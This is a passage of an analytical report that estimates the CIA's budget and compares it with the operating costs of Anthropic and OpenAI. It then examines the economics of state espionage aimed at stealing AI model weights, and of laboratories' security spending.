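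The leaked figures are requests. Congress appropriated $52.7 billion for the NIP that year, almost exactly what the administration had requested, but automatic spending cuts known as sequestration then reduced it to $49.0 billion. The CIA's share of the cut is not public. If Congress had granted the CIA's request in full and every agency had then lost the same proportion, the CIA would have received 14.7 × 49.0 / 52.7 = $13.7 billion.

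### Two estimates that agree too easily

The simplest way to update the 2013 figure is to assume that the CIA still gets the same share of the NIP. In the leaked request, that share was $14.7 billion of $52.6 billion, or 27.9%. The same share of the $78.1 billion that Congress appropriated for 2026 is $21.8 billion.

The other way is to assume that the CIA's budget has only kept pace with inflation since 2013. The US Consumer Price Index rose by roughly 38% between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2025, which turns $14.7 billion into about $20.3 billion. For fiscal 2026 and 2027, we assume inflation of 3% a year. If inflation were a percentage point higher or lower in both years, the 2027 figure would change by about $0.4 billion.

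| Method | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.9% of the NIP | $20.5 billion | $21.8 billion | $22.9 billion (from the request) |
| $14.7 billion, adjusted for inflation | $20.3 billion | $20.9 billion | $21.5 billion |
| $13.7 billion (after the 2013 cuts), adjusted for inflation | $18.9 billion | $19.4 billion | $20.0 billion |

The first two rows are close because both methods start from the same leaked number and the whole NIP grew at about the rate of inflation. Its 2025 appropriation was 39% larger than the 2013 request, while prices rose by 38%. Neither method uses any information about the CIA after 2013, so their agreement shouldn't add confidence in either estimate.

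The 2027 figure in the first row is also less reliable because it is 27.9% of the amount requested for the NIP, and Congress may appropriate less. For 2026, Congress gave the NIP $3.8 billion less than the administration requested. A cut of the same size in 2027 would reduce the estimate from $22.9 billion to $21.8 billion.

### How far the CIA's share could have moved

The CIA's share of intelligence spending has changed a great deal before. SecurityWeek reports that the agency accounted for $4.8 billion of a $43.4 billion budget in 1994, or 11%, with both figures in 2012 dollars. By 2013 its share seems to have grown to two and a half times that.

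Part of this increase probably comes from comparing shares of different budgets. A House committee published the 1994 numbers by mistake, and according to FAS they covered military as well as national intelligence. The New York Times put the total at $28 billion in a headline at the time, or about $43.4 billion in 2012 dollars. The 11% therefore appears to be the CIA's share of national and military intelligence combined. In 2013 the two requests came to $71.8 billion ($52.6 billion + $19.2 billion), and the CIA's share was 20%. On this basis, its share still nearly doubled in 19 years.

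Another change of that size would make both our methods badly wrong. If the CIA's share of the NIP had fallen since 2013 by as much as it rose before, the agency would have received about $12 billion in 2026. If the share had nearly doubled again, the agency would have received about $40 billion. We think either change is unlikely, because the earlier growth followed the attacks of September 2001, two wars and the CIA's expansion into drone strikes and paramilitary work. Nothing since 2013 seems to have changed the agency as much.

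Smaller changes are quite likely, in either direction. The United States left Afghanistan in 2021, so the CIA presumably no longer pays for militias and drones there on the scale of 2013. Satellites may also have taken a larger part of the NIP. But competition with China has given the CIA more to do, and agents, hackers and new technology all cost money. The CIA's share of the NIP could also change without any change in its own budget, if the government moved a large programme between the NIP and the MIP.

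We therefore allow the share to be five percentage points higher or lower than in 2013. For 2026, 23% of $78.1 billion is $18.0 billion and 33% is $25.8 billion, which gives our range of $18 billion to $26 billion. We chose the five points by judgement, and they are not a statistical margin of error. The range also includes the $19.4 billion we get by starting from the money left after the 2013 cuts.

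An agency may commit money in one year and pay the bills in the next, so its appropriation for a year can differ from what it spends that year. The difference is probably small compared with the width of the range.

### The $9 billion request for chips

In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced AI chips for the spy agencies, according to current and former officials quoted in *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some of the money would go to data centres that can run Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. The CIA, the NSA and other agencies had too few of these chips on their classified networks to use the newest versions of ChatGPT. The administration was also moving $800 million from other purposes to get computing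 capacity sooner.

The $9 billion request equals 11.5% of the entire NIP appropriation for 2026 and between a third and a half of what we think the CIA receives. It covers several agencies, though, and the CIA's share is unknown. We also don't know whether the $81.9 billion NIP request for 2027, which ODNI announced a month before the article, already included the chips. If the $9 billion is additional and much of it goes to the CIA, our 2027 figures are too low.

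Congress still had to approve the money. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* reports that the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill in July that would significantly increase funding for access to frontier AI models. That authorisation bill sets policy and permits spending, but the money itself has to come from an appropriations bill. The Senate's version of the appropriations bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a committee draft on 15 November. The committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, describes nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies together, so $9 billion would be less than 1% of the total and hard to identify.

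By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that Congress had approved the chips. Most intelligence spending is classified, so approval might never be announced.

Even with immediate approval, the agencies would have had to wait for the hardware, because Amazon Web Services and other companies run the classified networks in data centres physically separate from their commercial ones and would need time to build new data centres for these chips. An intelligence agency with a budget in the billions can evidently still be short of the hardware to run a frontier model, and a foreign service that stole a model could have the same difficulty.

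### The likely thieves publish even less

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence service. China does not publish the MSS's budget, and no leaked version comparable to the US budget Snowden leaked is public. The FBI director's figure of more than 175,000 Chinese hackers gives little help, because it isn't specific to the MSS and the cost per person is uncertain. At $30,000 each, the total would be about $5 billion a year, and at $100,000 it would be $17.5 billion.

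Our range for the CIA would be a poor guess for China's Ministry of State Security. The ministry collects intelligence abroad, but it also hunts foreign spies inside China, which in the United States is largely the FBI's job. It probably pays its staff much less than the CIA does, in which case its budget converted into dollars would understate how many people it can employ. It can also draw on companies and universities whose costs appear in other budgets.

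The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China as America's adversaries, and their intelligence budgets are no easier to measure. The old estimate for North Korea's cyber operations, $400 million to $800 million a year, is around 2% to 4% of the CIA's probable budget. Yet North Korea is a serious threat to companies far richer than its spy service.

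We use the CIA because its budget is partly documented and most readers have some idea of what the agency does. We don't expect it to steal American models. US law bars the CIA and the NSA from gathering intelligence inside the United States, according to the New York Times article. The agencies can also get the models more easily by asking for a contract. In May the NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos, and officials were completing a classified agreement to let it continue. A Chinese developer such as DeepSeek has more reason to see the CIA as a possible intruder.

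## Measuring what laboratories spend, and making the comparison

The comparison also requires a figure for what a laboratory spends. Companies report many figures that look like budgets, and the choice among them affects the result far more than the uncertainty about the CIA's budget does. For example, neither Anthropic's capital expenditure nor its valuation measures its annual spending. Its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was about 2% of $21.8 billion, our central estimate of the CIA's budget for fiscal 2026, and investors valued the company in November at about 69 times that estimate.

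### Why operating costs come closest

The CIA's appropriation pays for a year of salaries, buildings, equipment, agents and services. The nearest thing in a company's accounts is its operating costs, which cover salaries, offices, marketing and the computers it rents. News reports often leave out the total, but it is easy to work out, because an operating loss is the amount by which operating costs exceed revenue:

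operating costs = revenue + operating loss.

Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed an S-1, the prospectus a company gives the US stock market regulator before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives 2025 revenue of $4,585 million and an operating loss of $8,060 million, so Anthropic's costs were $12,645 million. Reuters had seen a copy of the prospectus a month earlier, and its article, published by Business Standard as *Anthropic's IPO filings*, puts total operating expenses at $12.65 billion, which confirms that total.

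Anthropic added its third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November. The 2026 figures below come from these two filings, as reported by Financial Express and in the research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. All are in millions of dollars.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Operating costs | Of which computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4,585 | 8,060 | 12,645 | 7,330 |
| January to June 2026 | 16,286 | 693 | 16,979 | 8,945 |
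| July to September 2026 | 16,956 | 567 | 17,523 | 9,863 |
| January to September 2026 | 33,242 | 1,260 | 34,502 | 18,808 |

"Computing" here means the costs Anthropic calls "compute and infrastructure", which cover both training models and running them for customers. It made up 58% of Anthropic's costs in 2025 and 55% in the first nine months of 2026. The 2025 total includes the $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. Without it, costs would have been $11.1 billion.

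Operating costs don't match an appropriation exactly, because an appropriation has to cover the full price of new equipment, whereas a company spreads that price over the years it uses the equipment. This has made little difference for Anthropic so far, because it rents most of its computing and its operating costs include the full rent. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company spent only $482 million on long-lived assets in the first half of 2026. But it also reports that Anthropic has started buying chips for some data centres that other companies run, so a comparison for later years will have to account for those purchases.

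Some operating costs are also not cash. Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares, and in the third quarter it recorded about $2 billion for matching donations. Leaving out share-based pay and non-cash donations, as its "adjusted" results do, would reduce its costs for the nine months from $34.5 billion to about $29 billion. We count the shares because Anthropic uses them to pay for work that the CIA has to pay for in cash. The donations arguably should be left out, but they are too small to change the result of the comparison.

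### Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss

Headlines about the S-1 reported Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, which is nearly four times our estimate of the CIA's yearly budget. Anthropic spent far less than $80.7 billion, because about $72.4 billion of the loss came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares. Suppose a company worth $100 billion borrows $1 billion through a note that will become 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises to $900 billion, those shares will be worth $9 billion, and the company has to record a debt of about $9 billion instead of $1 billion. The extra $8 billion appears in the accounts as a loss, although no money has left the company. Anthropic had borrowed this way from Amazon and Google, so it reported an enormous loss when its value soared.

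Muppidi and Hirsch explain this mechanism clearly in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, but they call the $72.4 billion a one-time charge. The third quarter included another $21.9 billion charge of the same kind. These revaluations make up $94.3 billion of the $104.0 billion net loss for the nine months.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the operating loss, which excludes the revaluations, was only $693 million for the half-year. That figure doesn't measure spending either, because it is costs minus revenue. In the second quarter Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Its costs that quarter were $10.6 billion, well above the previous quarter's.

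The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar simplification in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, where he concludes that Anthropic "has spent very little money" because it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. That is true of its investors' money, but its operating costs from the start of 2023 to June 2026 add up to $33.6 billion, and customers paid for much of that.

### Income, contracts and share prices

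A revenue run rate is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a year, typically one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October 2026. The panel at the top of Sacra's profile lists this figure as revenue for 2026, so a reader could mistake it for the full year's total. Anthropic's actual revenue over nine months was $33.2 billion.

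The run rate would be a poor substitute for costs even if everyone labelled it correctly. Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was $9 billion, less than the company spent that year. The $80 billion figure is probably much more than its total spending for 2026. A fast-growing company's run rate can understate or overstate its costs, depending on whether its costs or its sales have grown faster.

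Of all the spending figures, multi-year commitments produce the largest ratios. In the November amendment, Anthropic disclosed purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, or 41 times our estimate of the CIA's budget. It expects to incur about half of this by the end of 2030, an average of about $105 billion a year. Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045, at about $30 billion a year.

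Published totals also differ, mostly because they include different contracts. The draft that Reuters saw in September gave a total of $518 billion. Tully adds up seven contracts worth $630 billion and notes that 70% of that, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. The New York Times tally that Muppidi and Hirsch cite is $807 billion, but it includes a deal with SpaceX that can be ended on 90 days' notice starting in 2027. The $895.4 billion in the amendment includes contracts that Anthropic signed after September.

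About $69.8 billion of the commitments falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, the same period as the US government's fiscal year 2027. That is about three times our $22.9 billion estimate for the CIA in that year. However, the figure covers scheduled payments, almost all for computing, and some may buy equipment whose cost the accounts will spread over several years.

Valuation is the furthest from a budget, because it reflects what investors expect all of a company's future profits to be worth. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. On 18 November the company set the price at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). When trading began on 19 November, the shares opened at $111.50 and the valuation rose to about $2 trillion, according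 to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The $500 billion increase equals about 23 years of the CIA's budget, but Anthropic's spending had not changed.

The share sale brought Anthropic about $79.4 billion in cash. Anthropic can spend that money over as many years as it likes, so the money is a reserve rather than a yearly budget.

### OpenAI's leaked accounts

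OpenAI's figures are less certain because they come from a leak. Zitron (2026) reported them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, based on what he describes as audited financial documents. Zitron is a harsh critic of the AI industry, but he says the Financial Times independently verified the documents, and an Ars Technica article reposted on SoylentNews also says the newspaper reviewed them. We think the main figures are reliable, though outsiders can't read the notes that would explain them.

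| OpenAI's costs | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $7.8 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Cost of revenue (mainly providing the products) | $2.7 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.9 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Total | $12.5 billion | $34.0 billion |

Microsoft received $17.2 billion, about half of the 2025 total. Zitron believes the largest part, $10.6 billion listed under research and development, paid for training models. Another $6.0 billion was listed as a cost of revenue and probably paid for answering users. The documents don't give a total for computing from all suppliers, so we can't calculate a share comparable with Anthropic's 58%.

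OpenAI's net loss is even more confusing than Anthropic's because it has three versions. The full net loss was $60.35 billion, including $41.55 billion from revaluing investors' interests and warrants. OpenAI assigned $21.8 billion of the loss to other holders of interests in the business, which left $38.5 billion attributable to the company. The Financial Times' source said the attributable loss would have been about $8 billion without a non-recurring charge.

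Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, suggests that the $8 billion figure better reflects OpenAI's underlying operations. We disagree, because that figure leaves out the losses assigned to other holders. The operating loss was $20.9 billion, and even that understates spending because it is net of $13.1 billion in revenue.

We know of no comparable accounts for 2026. OpenAI's costs would have had to fall by about a quarter from their 2025 level to return to our range for the CIA. Costs nearly tripled in 2025, so such a fall seems very unlikely.

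### Matching Anthropic's year to the CIA's

To compare Anthropic with the CIA over fiscal 2026, we need Anthropic's costs for the last quarter of 2025 as well as the $34.5 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Press accounts of the filings don't give that quarter's costs, but they give enough information to put bounds on them.

The lower limit is the $2.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the fourth quarter of 2025. That is the $7.33 billion it spent over the full year minus the $4.38 billion it spent in the first nine months.

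For the upper limit, we start with the $12.65 billion total for 2025 and subtract the least that Anthropic can have spent before October. In the first half of the year it had revenue of $1.16 billion and an operating loss of $2.1 billion, so its costs were about $3.3 billion. Its computing bill for the first nine months was $4.38 billion, and TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* puts the bill for the first half at $2.3 billion, so it spent at least $2.1 billion in the third quarter on computing alone. That leaves at most about $7.3 billion for the last quarter.

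Anthropic's costs for fiscal 2026 were therefore between $37 billion and $42 billion.

By the same arithmetic, Anthropic was outspending the CIA by the second quarter of 2026, and possibly earlier. Our range for the agency is equivalent to between $4.5 billion and $6.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's costs were near the top of that range in the first quarter, at $6.4 billion, and well above it in the second, at $10.6 billion. They rose to $17.5 billion in the third.

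Growth this fast makes annualised figures unreliable. Multiplying the first quarter's costs by four gives $26 billion a year, while multiplying the third quarter's gives $70 billion. Doubling the first half gives $34 billion, and scaling up the nine months gives $46 billion. The third quarter may have been unusually expensive, because Anthropic bought $5 billion of extra computing on short-term contracts that cost more than its usual ones. If the fourth quarter's costs match the third's, Anthropic will have spent $52 billion in calendar 2026.

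### The ratios

The table compares each laboratory's costs with our estimate of the CIA's budget for the same-numbered fiscal year. That estimate is $20.5 billion for 2025 and $21.8 billion for 2026. The ratios in brackets use our range for the CIA, which is $18 billion to $26 billion for 2026 and, by the same method, $17 billion to $24 billion for 2025. The CIA's 2013 figure is the leaked request for $14.7 billion, not adjusted for inflation. The figures for the NIP, which funds national intelligence as a whole, are the appropriations of $73.3 billion for 2025 and $78.1 billion for 2026.

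| Laboratory and period | Operating costs | Ratio to the CIA estimate | Ratio to the CIA's 2013 request | Ratio to the NIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, calendar 2025 | $12.6 billion | 0.6 (0.5–0.8) | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| OpenAI, calendar 2025 (leaked) | $34.0 billion | 1.7 (1.4–2.0) | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026, not annualised | $34.5 billion | 1.6 (1.3–1.9) | 2.3 | 0.44 |
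| Anthropic, October 2025 to September 2026 (our estimate) | $37–42 billion | 1.7–1.9 (1.5–2.3) | 2.5–2.8 | 0.48–0.53 |
| Anthropic, calendar 2026, if the fourth quarter repeats the third | $52.0 billion | 2.4 (2.0–2.9) | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 multiplied by four | $70.1 billion | 3.2 (2.7–3.9) | 4.8 | 0.90 |

For Anthropic we would use the fourth row, because it covers the same 12 months as the CIA's budget. The third row is a useful check, because Anthropic's actual costs in those nine months were higher than the top of our range for the CIA's whole year. The conclusion that Anthropic now spends more therefore does not depend on annualised figures.

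Anthropic spent well under the CIA's budget in 2025 and well over it in 2026. OpenAI passed the CIA a year earlier. Its costs in 2024 were $12.5 billion, about 0.6 times the CIA's share of that year's NIP, and in 2025 it spent more than the CIA. Neither company has spent as much in a year as the whole NIP, although Anthropic was not far below that rate by the third quarter of 2026.

### Google and Meta

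The table has no row for Google or Meta because neither publishes separate accounts for its AI laboratory, and outsiders cannot work them out. Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, which Google uses in its search engine, phones, browser and office software. An engineer who makes Gemini answer faster is both doing AI research and improving a search product, and Google can reasonably assign her salary to either. Meta's AI spending is hard to separate for the same reason, because the company also uses AI to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks.

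Data centres are a larger problem, because Google's train its own models, run its other products and serve outside customers, including Anthropic. Sacra reports that Anthropic's contracts include a hosting commitment of at least $121.3 billion to Google. If we treated all of Google's data centre spending as its laboratory's budget, we would include machines that a competitor uses. Adding Anthropic's costs to Google's would then count some computing twice, as would adding OpenAI's to Microsoft's.

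An invented example shows how wide the resulting range would be. Suppose a company spends $150 billion a year on data centres and its laboratory uses between 10% and 50% of them. The laboratory's share is then between $15 billion and $75 billion, or 0.7 to 3.4 times our estimate for the CIA, before we count any salaries. Google as a whole spends far more than the CIA, but it did so long before it had a frontier laboratory, so that comparison doesn't show how much the laboratory spends.

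### How much the other choices matter

Apart from the choice of year, the comparison depends most on whether we count computing. Anthropic spent about $21.8 billion on computing in fiscal 2026, which is also our central estimate of the CIA's entire budget. Its other spending came to between $16 billion and $20 billion, or 0.7 to 0.9 times the CIA's budget, so Anthropic outspends the agency only when computing is included.

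We still think computing belongs in the comparison, because the CIA pays for its own computers out of its appropriation and a laboratory would have nothing to sell without the ones it rents. But the budget comparison is badly misleading as a guide to staff numbers. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which is a quarter of the CIA's workforce in 2013. Its costs for fiscal 2026 come to at least $7 million per employee, compared with about $680,000 at the CIA in the leaked request.

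The comparison also depends on whether we count the cost of finding and serving customers, since the CIA has no commercial customers. Without cost of revenue and marketing, OpenAI's costs for 2025 fall from $34.0 billion to $20.8 billion, almost exactly our estimate for the CIA. We can't make a similar calculation for Anthropic from Sacra's figure for computing, because it combines the computing used for research with the computing used to answer customers.

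Uncertainty about the CIA's budget affects the comparison less than these choices do. To match OpenAI's spending in 2025, the agency would have needed 46% of the NIP, compared with 28% in the 2013 request. Even a 2026 CIA budget of about $40 billion, our unlikely upper extreme, would only roughly match Anthropic's spending.

### Errors that are easy to make

The claim that an AI company spends more than the CIA can be right or badly wrong, depending on which figures are compared. The easiest mistake is to compare a half-year with a year. Anthropic's costs of $17.0 billion are lower than the CIA's $21.8 billion, but they cover only the first half of 2026, while the CIA's figure covers a full year.

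Press reports of the November amendment can also mislead. Financial Express correctly reports that Anthropic's computing expenses for the nine months increased by $14.4 billion, but the total is $4.4 billion higher, because Anthropic had already spent that much in the same months of 2025. The figure of $16.8 billion for third-quarter revenue, which Mowshowitz quotes from Bloomberg, is now out of date, though using it would make a difference of only 1%.

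Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue a year earlier as about $11.5 billion. The correct figure is about $1.4 billion, and $11.5 billion was the previous quarter's revenue. The article also applies the third quarter's growth rate of 1,127% to the nine months, when revenue grew 1,206%.

The most likely mistake with the CIA's budget is to treat the leaked $14.7 billion as current, which makes a laboratory look about 40% larger relative to the agency than our 2025 estimate does. Anthropic's 2025 costs then come to 86% of the CIA's budget, when 62% is a better estimate. If someone mistakes the $132 billion requested for all US intelligence in 2027 for the CIA's budget, Anthropic's fiscal 2026 costs look like about a third of the agency's budget, when they were probably closer to twice that budget.

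## Deciding what the budget comparison shows about security

Outspending the CIA does not show that a company can keep out a foreign spy service. That conclusion depends on three doubtful assumptions: that a large total budget means a large security budget, that defence costs about as much as attack, and that a company can buy whatever protects a state's secrets.

### Most of the money buys computing

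Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, put Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, well below the $12.6 billion in the company's own accounts. Its breakdown gives $4.1 billion for computing in research and development, $2.7 billion for computing to serve customers, and $2.9 billion for staff. Neither this breakdown nor the leaked OpenAI accounts list security separately. We know of no published security budget for any frontier laboratory.

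CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes the prospectus's warnings about hackers and insiders, but gives no figure for what Anthropic spends to stop them. Some of the defences are probably cheap. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that Anthropic had built an in-house security team by March 2025 and planned to sweep its offices for hidden devices. OpenAI later found one such device, a recorder.

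Anthropic spent $16 billion to $20 billion on things other than computing in fiscal 2026, and almost any share of that could have gone to security. A 2% share would be at most $0.4 billion, while a 10% share could be as much as $2 billion. Both percentages are invented, but no public information rules out either one.

### An attacker may need only one way in

Nevo and colleagues write that in most cases an attacker can compromise an organisation's security through only one of the 38 attack vectors they list. Strong protection against one category of attack does not protect against the others, and some attacks are very cheap. They mention a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

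If a laboratory has an independent 95% chance of blocking each of the 38 vectors, its chance of blocking all of them is only 0.95³⁸, or 14%. Raising each chance to 99% gives 68%. This calculation understates the defender's chances, because a theft usually takes several steps and layers of defence can stop the attacker at any of them. The cost of defence therefore depends a good deal on how a laboratory arranges its systems, and there is no reason to expect it to match the cost of attack.

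Security measures can also slow a laboratory's work, and that loss doesn't appear in a security budget. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner considers measures that slow work by 10%. For a company that spends $40 billion a year on operations, that is roughly $4 billion of lost work a year, which may be far more than the measures themselves cost.

### The CIA has lost secrets too

A budget the size of the CIA's is not enough to protect secrets. In 2017 WikiLeaks said it had obtained a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, and the budget comparison itself relies on a document that a contractor took from the NSA. Nevo and colleagues list US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

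A company can't buy some of the protection a state has, such as the power to imprison people for leaking. Other protection does not exist yet. Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody could feasibly protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers. They thought the necessary measures, such as hardware that holds the weights and lets only the model's answers out, might take about five years to develop and deploy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers could make some improvements fairly quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. A rich company can start early and try several designs at once, but development still takes time.

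*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that laboratories face threats from states that no company can address alone. It draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to laboratories and could profit from the partnerships with government that the paper recommends. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Aschenbrenner, who had no security-testing business, reached much the same view two years earlier.

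### Does heavy spending attract spies?

The same budgets could suggest the opposite conclusion, that a laboratory which spends as much as the CIA must be an unusually valuable target. This is partly true, because hackers tend to prefer larger companies, which have more to steal and more ways in, and a laboratory that spends heavily on training usually has a better model.

But a thief can't take most of what a laboratory's money buys. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's combined rocket and AI company, up to $120.5 billion for computing, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Someone who stole Claude's weights would get none of that capacity. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that running a stolen model on the scale of today's leading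 products could cost a thief far more than its owner paid to train it.

A laboratory's total spending is a weak guide to what a spy can gain from it, because its most valuable secrets may be very small. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that some algorithmic secrets were worth $100 million and consisted of a few lines of code, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*. He was asking for government help at the time, so he had a reason to choose a striking figure. Still, a small laboratory that finds such a secret may be a better target than a company with ten times its budget.

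### When an operation pays

An attacker doesn't need to match a laboratory's budget. He needs an operation whose expected gain is greater than its cost:

*pV* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of what he would obtain, and *C* is the cost. Dividing *C* by *p* gives the smallest gain that makes the operation worthwhile. The table uses RAND's upper limits for the cost of a state's standard and top-priority operations.

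| Chance of success | Gain needed for a $10 million operation | Gain needed for a $1 billion operation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 million | $20 billion |
| 20% | $50 million | $5 billion |
| 50% | $20 million | $2 billion |

A billion dollars is about 5% of our central estimate of the CIA's yearly budget, and the operation would spend it over several years. An agency of that size could afford the operation, but it would have to give up other work. In 2013 the CIA asked for only about $3 billion for all its agents and hackers.

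Amodei's $100 million secret would justify a $10 million operation with more than a 10% chance of success. By itself, it would not justify a $1 billion operation, even one that was certain to succeed. With a 20% chance of success, the larger operation would have to bring back the equivalent of 50 such secrets to break even.

Another possible measure of the gain is the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research computing in 2025. If stealing the results would have saved a thief that sum, a $1 billion operation with a 20% chance of success would still have lost money on average. A $10 million operation would have made money on average if its chance of success was above 0.25%. Cheap operations look like much better value, so a laboratory should expect many of them before it faces a top-priority one.

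These calculations leave out some benefits and costs that matter to a state. Chinese companies can't freely buy the best chips, so avoiding a large training run may be worth more to them than the run would cost an American company. A military advantage also has no market price. But exposure can bring sanctions or retaliation. If a state expects a 50% chance of being caught and a penalty worth $4 billion, the expected cost of the operation rises by $2 billion. At a 20% chance of success, the gain it needs to break even then rises from $5 billion to $15 billion.

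### How quickly a stolen model loses value

A stolen model is worth much less once anyone can download an equally good one. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports a similar gap by a second measure, with the open model GLM-5.2 matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

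Suppose that having the best closed model instead of the best open one is worth *m* dollars a month, that open models catch up after *L* months, and that the thief starts using the stolen model *d* months after its release. If the advantage disappears completely when they catch up, the gain is

*V* = *m*(*L* − *d*).

At a hypothetical $1 billion a month, a model stolen and running on the day of its release is worth $4 billion, already less than the $5 billion needed to justify the top-priority operation at a 20% chance of success. This result depends heavily on the lag, and estimates of the lag differ.

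| Estimate of the lag | Months | Gain if used on release | Gain if used a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI | 4 | $4 billion | $3 billion |
| Cyber capability, Epoch AI | 6–7 | $6–7 billion | $5–6 billion |
| General capability, if the true lag is twice as long | 8 | $8 billion | $7 billion |

The cyber figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, published in October 2026. This longer lag is probably more relevant to a spy service, which may care about hacking more than anything else a model can do. The last row is based on a finding in *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post's private tests may instead overstate the gap, because some companies that host open models run them badly.

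The value of the lead also depends on the buyer. *Are Open Models Catching Up* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic rich. A company that needs a model only for those tasks has little reason to steal Claude.

The training cost that a thief avoids also falls over time. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had been falling about fourfold a year. If that rate holds for newer models, one that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $630 million to match in four months and $250 million in a year.

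A thief can keep an advantage longer by stealing a model before its release. An intruder who stays inside the network can take each new model as the laboratory finishes it, so one successful operation might supply models for years. If open models keep up partly by distilling closed ones, as Anthropic alleges, stopping distillation would leave them further behind and make the closed models' weights more tempting to steal.

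### How much a company should spend on defence

A company has a similar calculation to make. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should add to its existing security to protect a given set of information. They let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds without the extra spending, and *L* the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attacks at all. The expected loss is then *vL*. If the firm spends *z* more on security, the chance that an attack succeeds falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the expected net benefit is

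[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*.

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. How soon that happens depends on how *S* falls, and Gordon and Loeb studied two classes of function:

*S*ᴵ = *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β* and *S*ᴵᴵ = *v*^(*αz* + 1).

Here *α* > 0 and *β* ≥ 1 measure how productive the spending is. For both classes, the best amount to spend is at most 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss.

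The second class shows where 1/*e* comes from. For a fixed *v*, each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so *S* = *ve*^(−*az*), where *a* = −*α* ln *v*. Setting the marginal benefit equal to one dollar gives *z*\* = ln(*avL*)/*a*. Let *x* = *avL*. The best spending as a fraction of the expected loss is then (ln *x*)/*x*, which reaches its maximum of 1/*e* when *x* = *e*.

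For a 10% chance of losing $20 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion and the ceiling is $2 billion / *e*, or about $0.74 billion. Both inputs are invented, and the ceiling is proportional to each. If a theft would cut a $2 trillion company's value by a tenth, the loss would be $200 billion and the ceiling, at the same 10% chance, about $7.4 billion.

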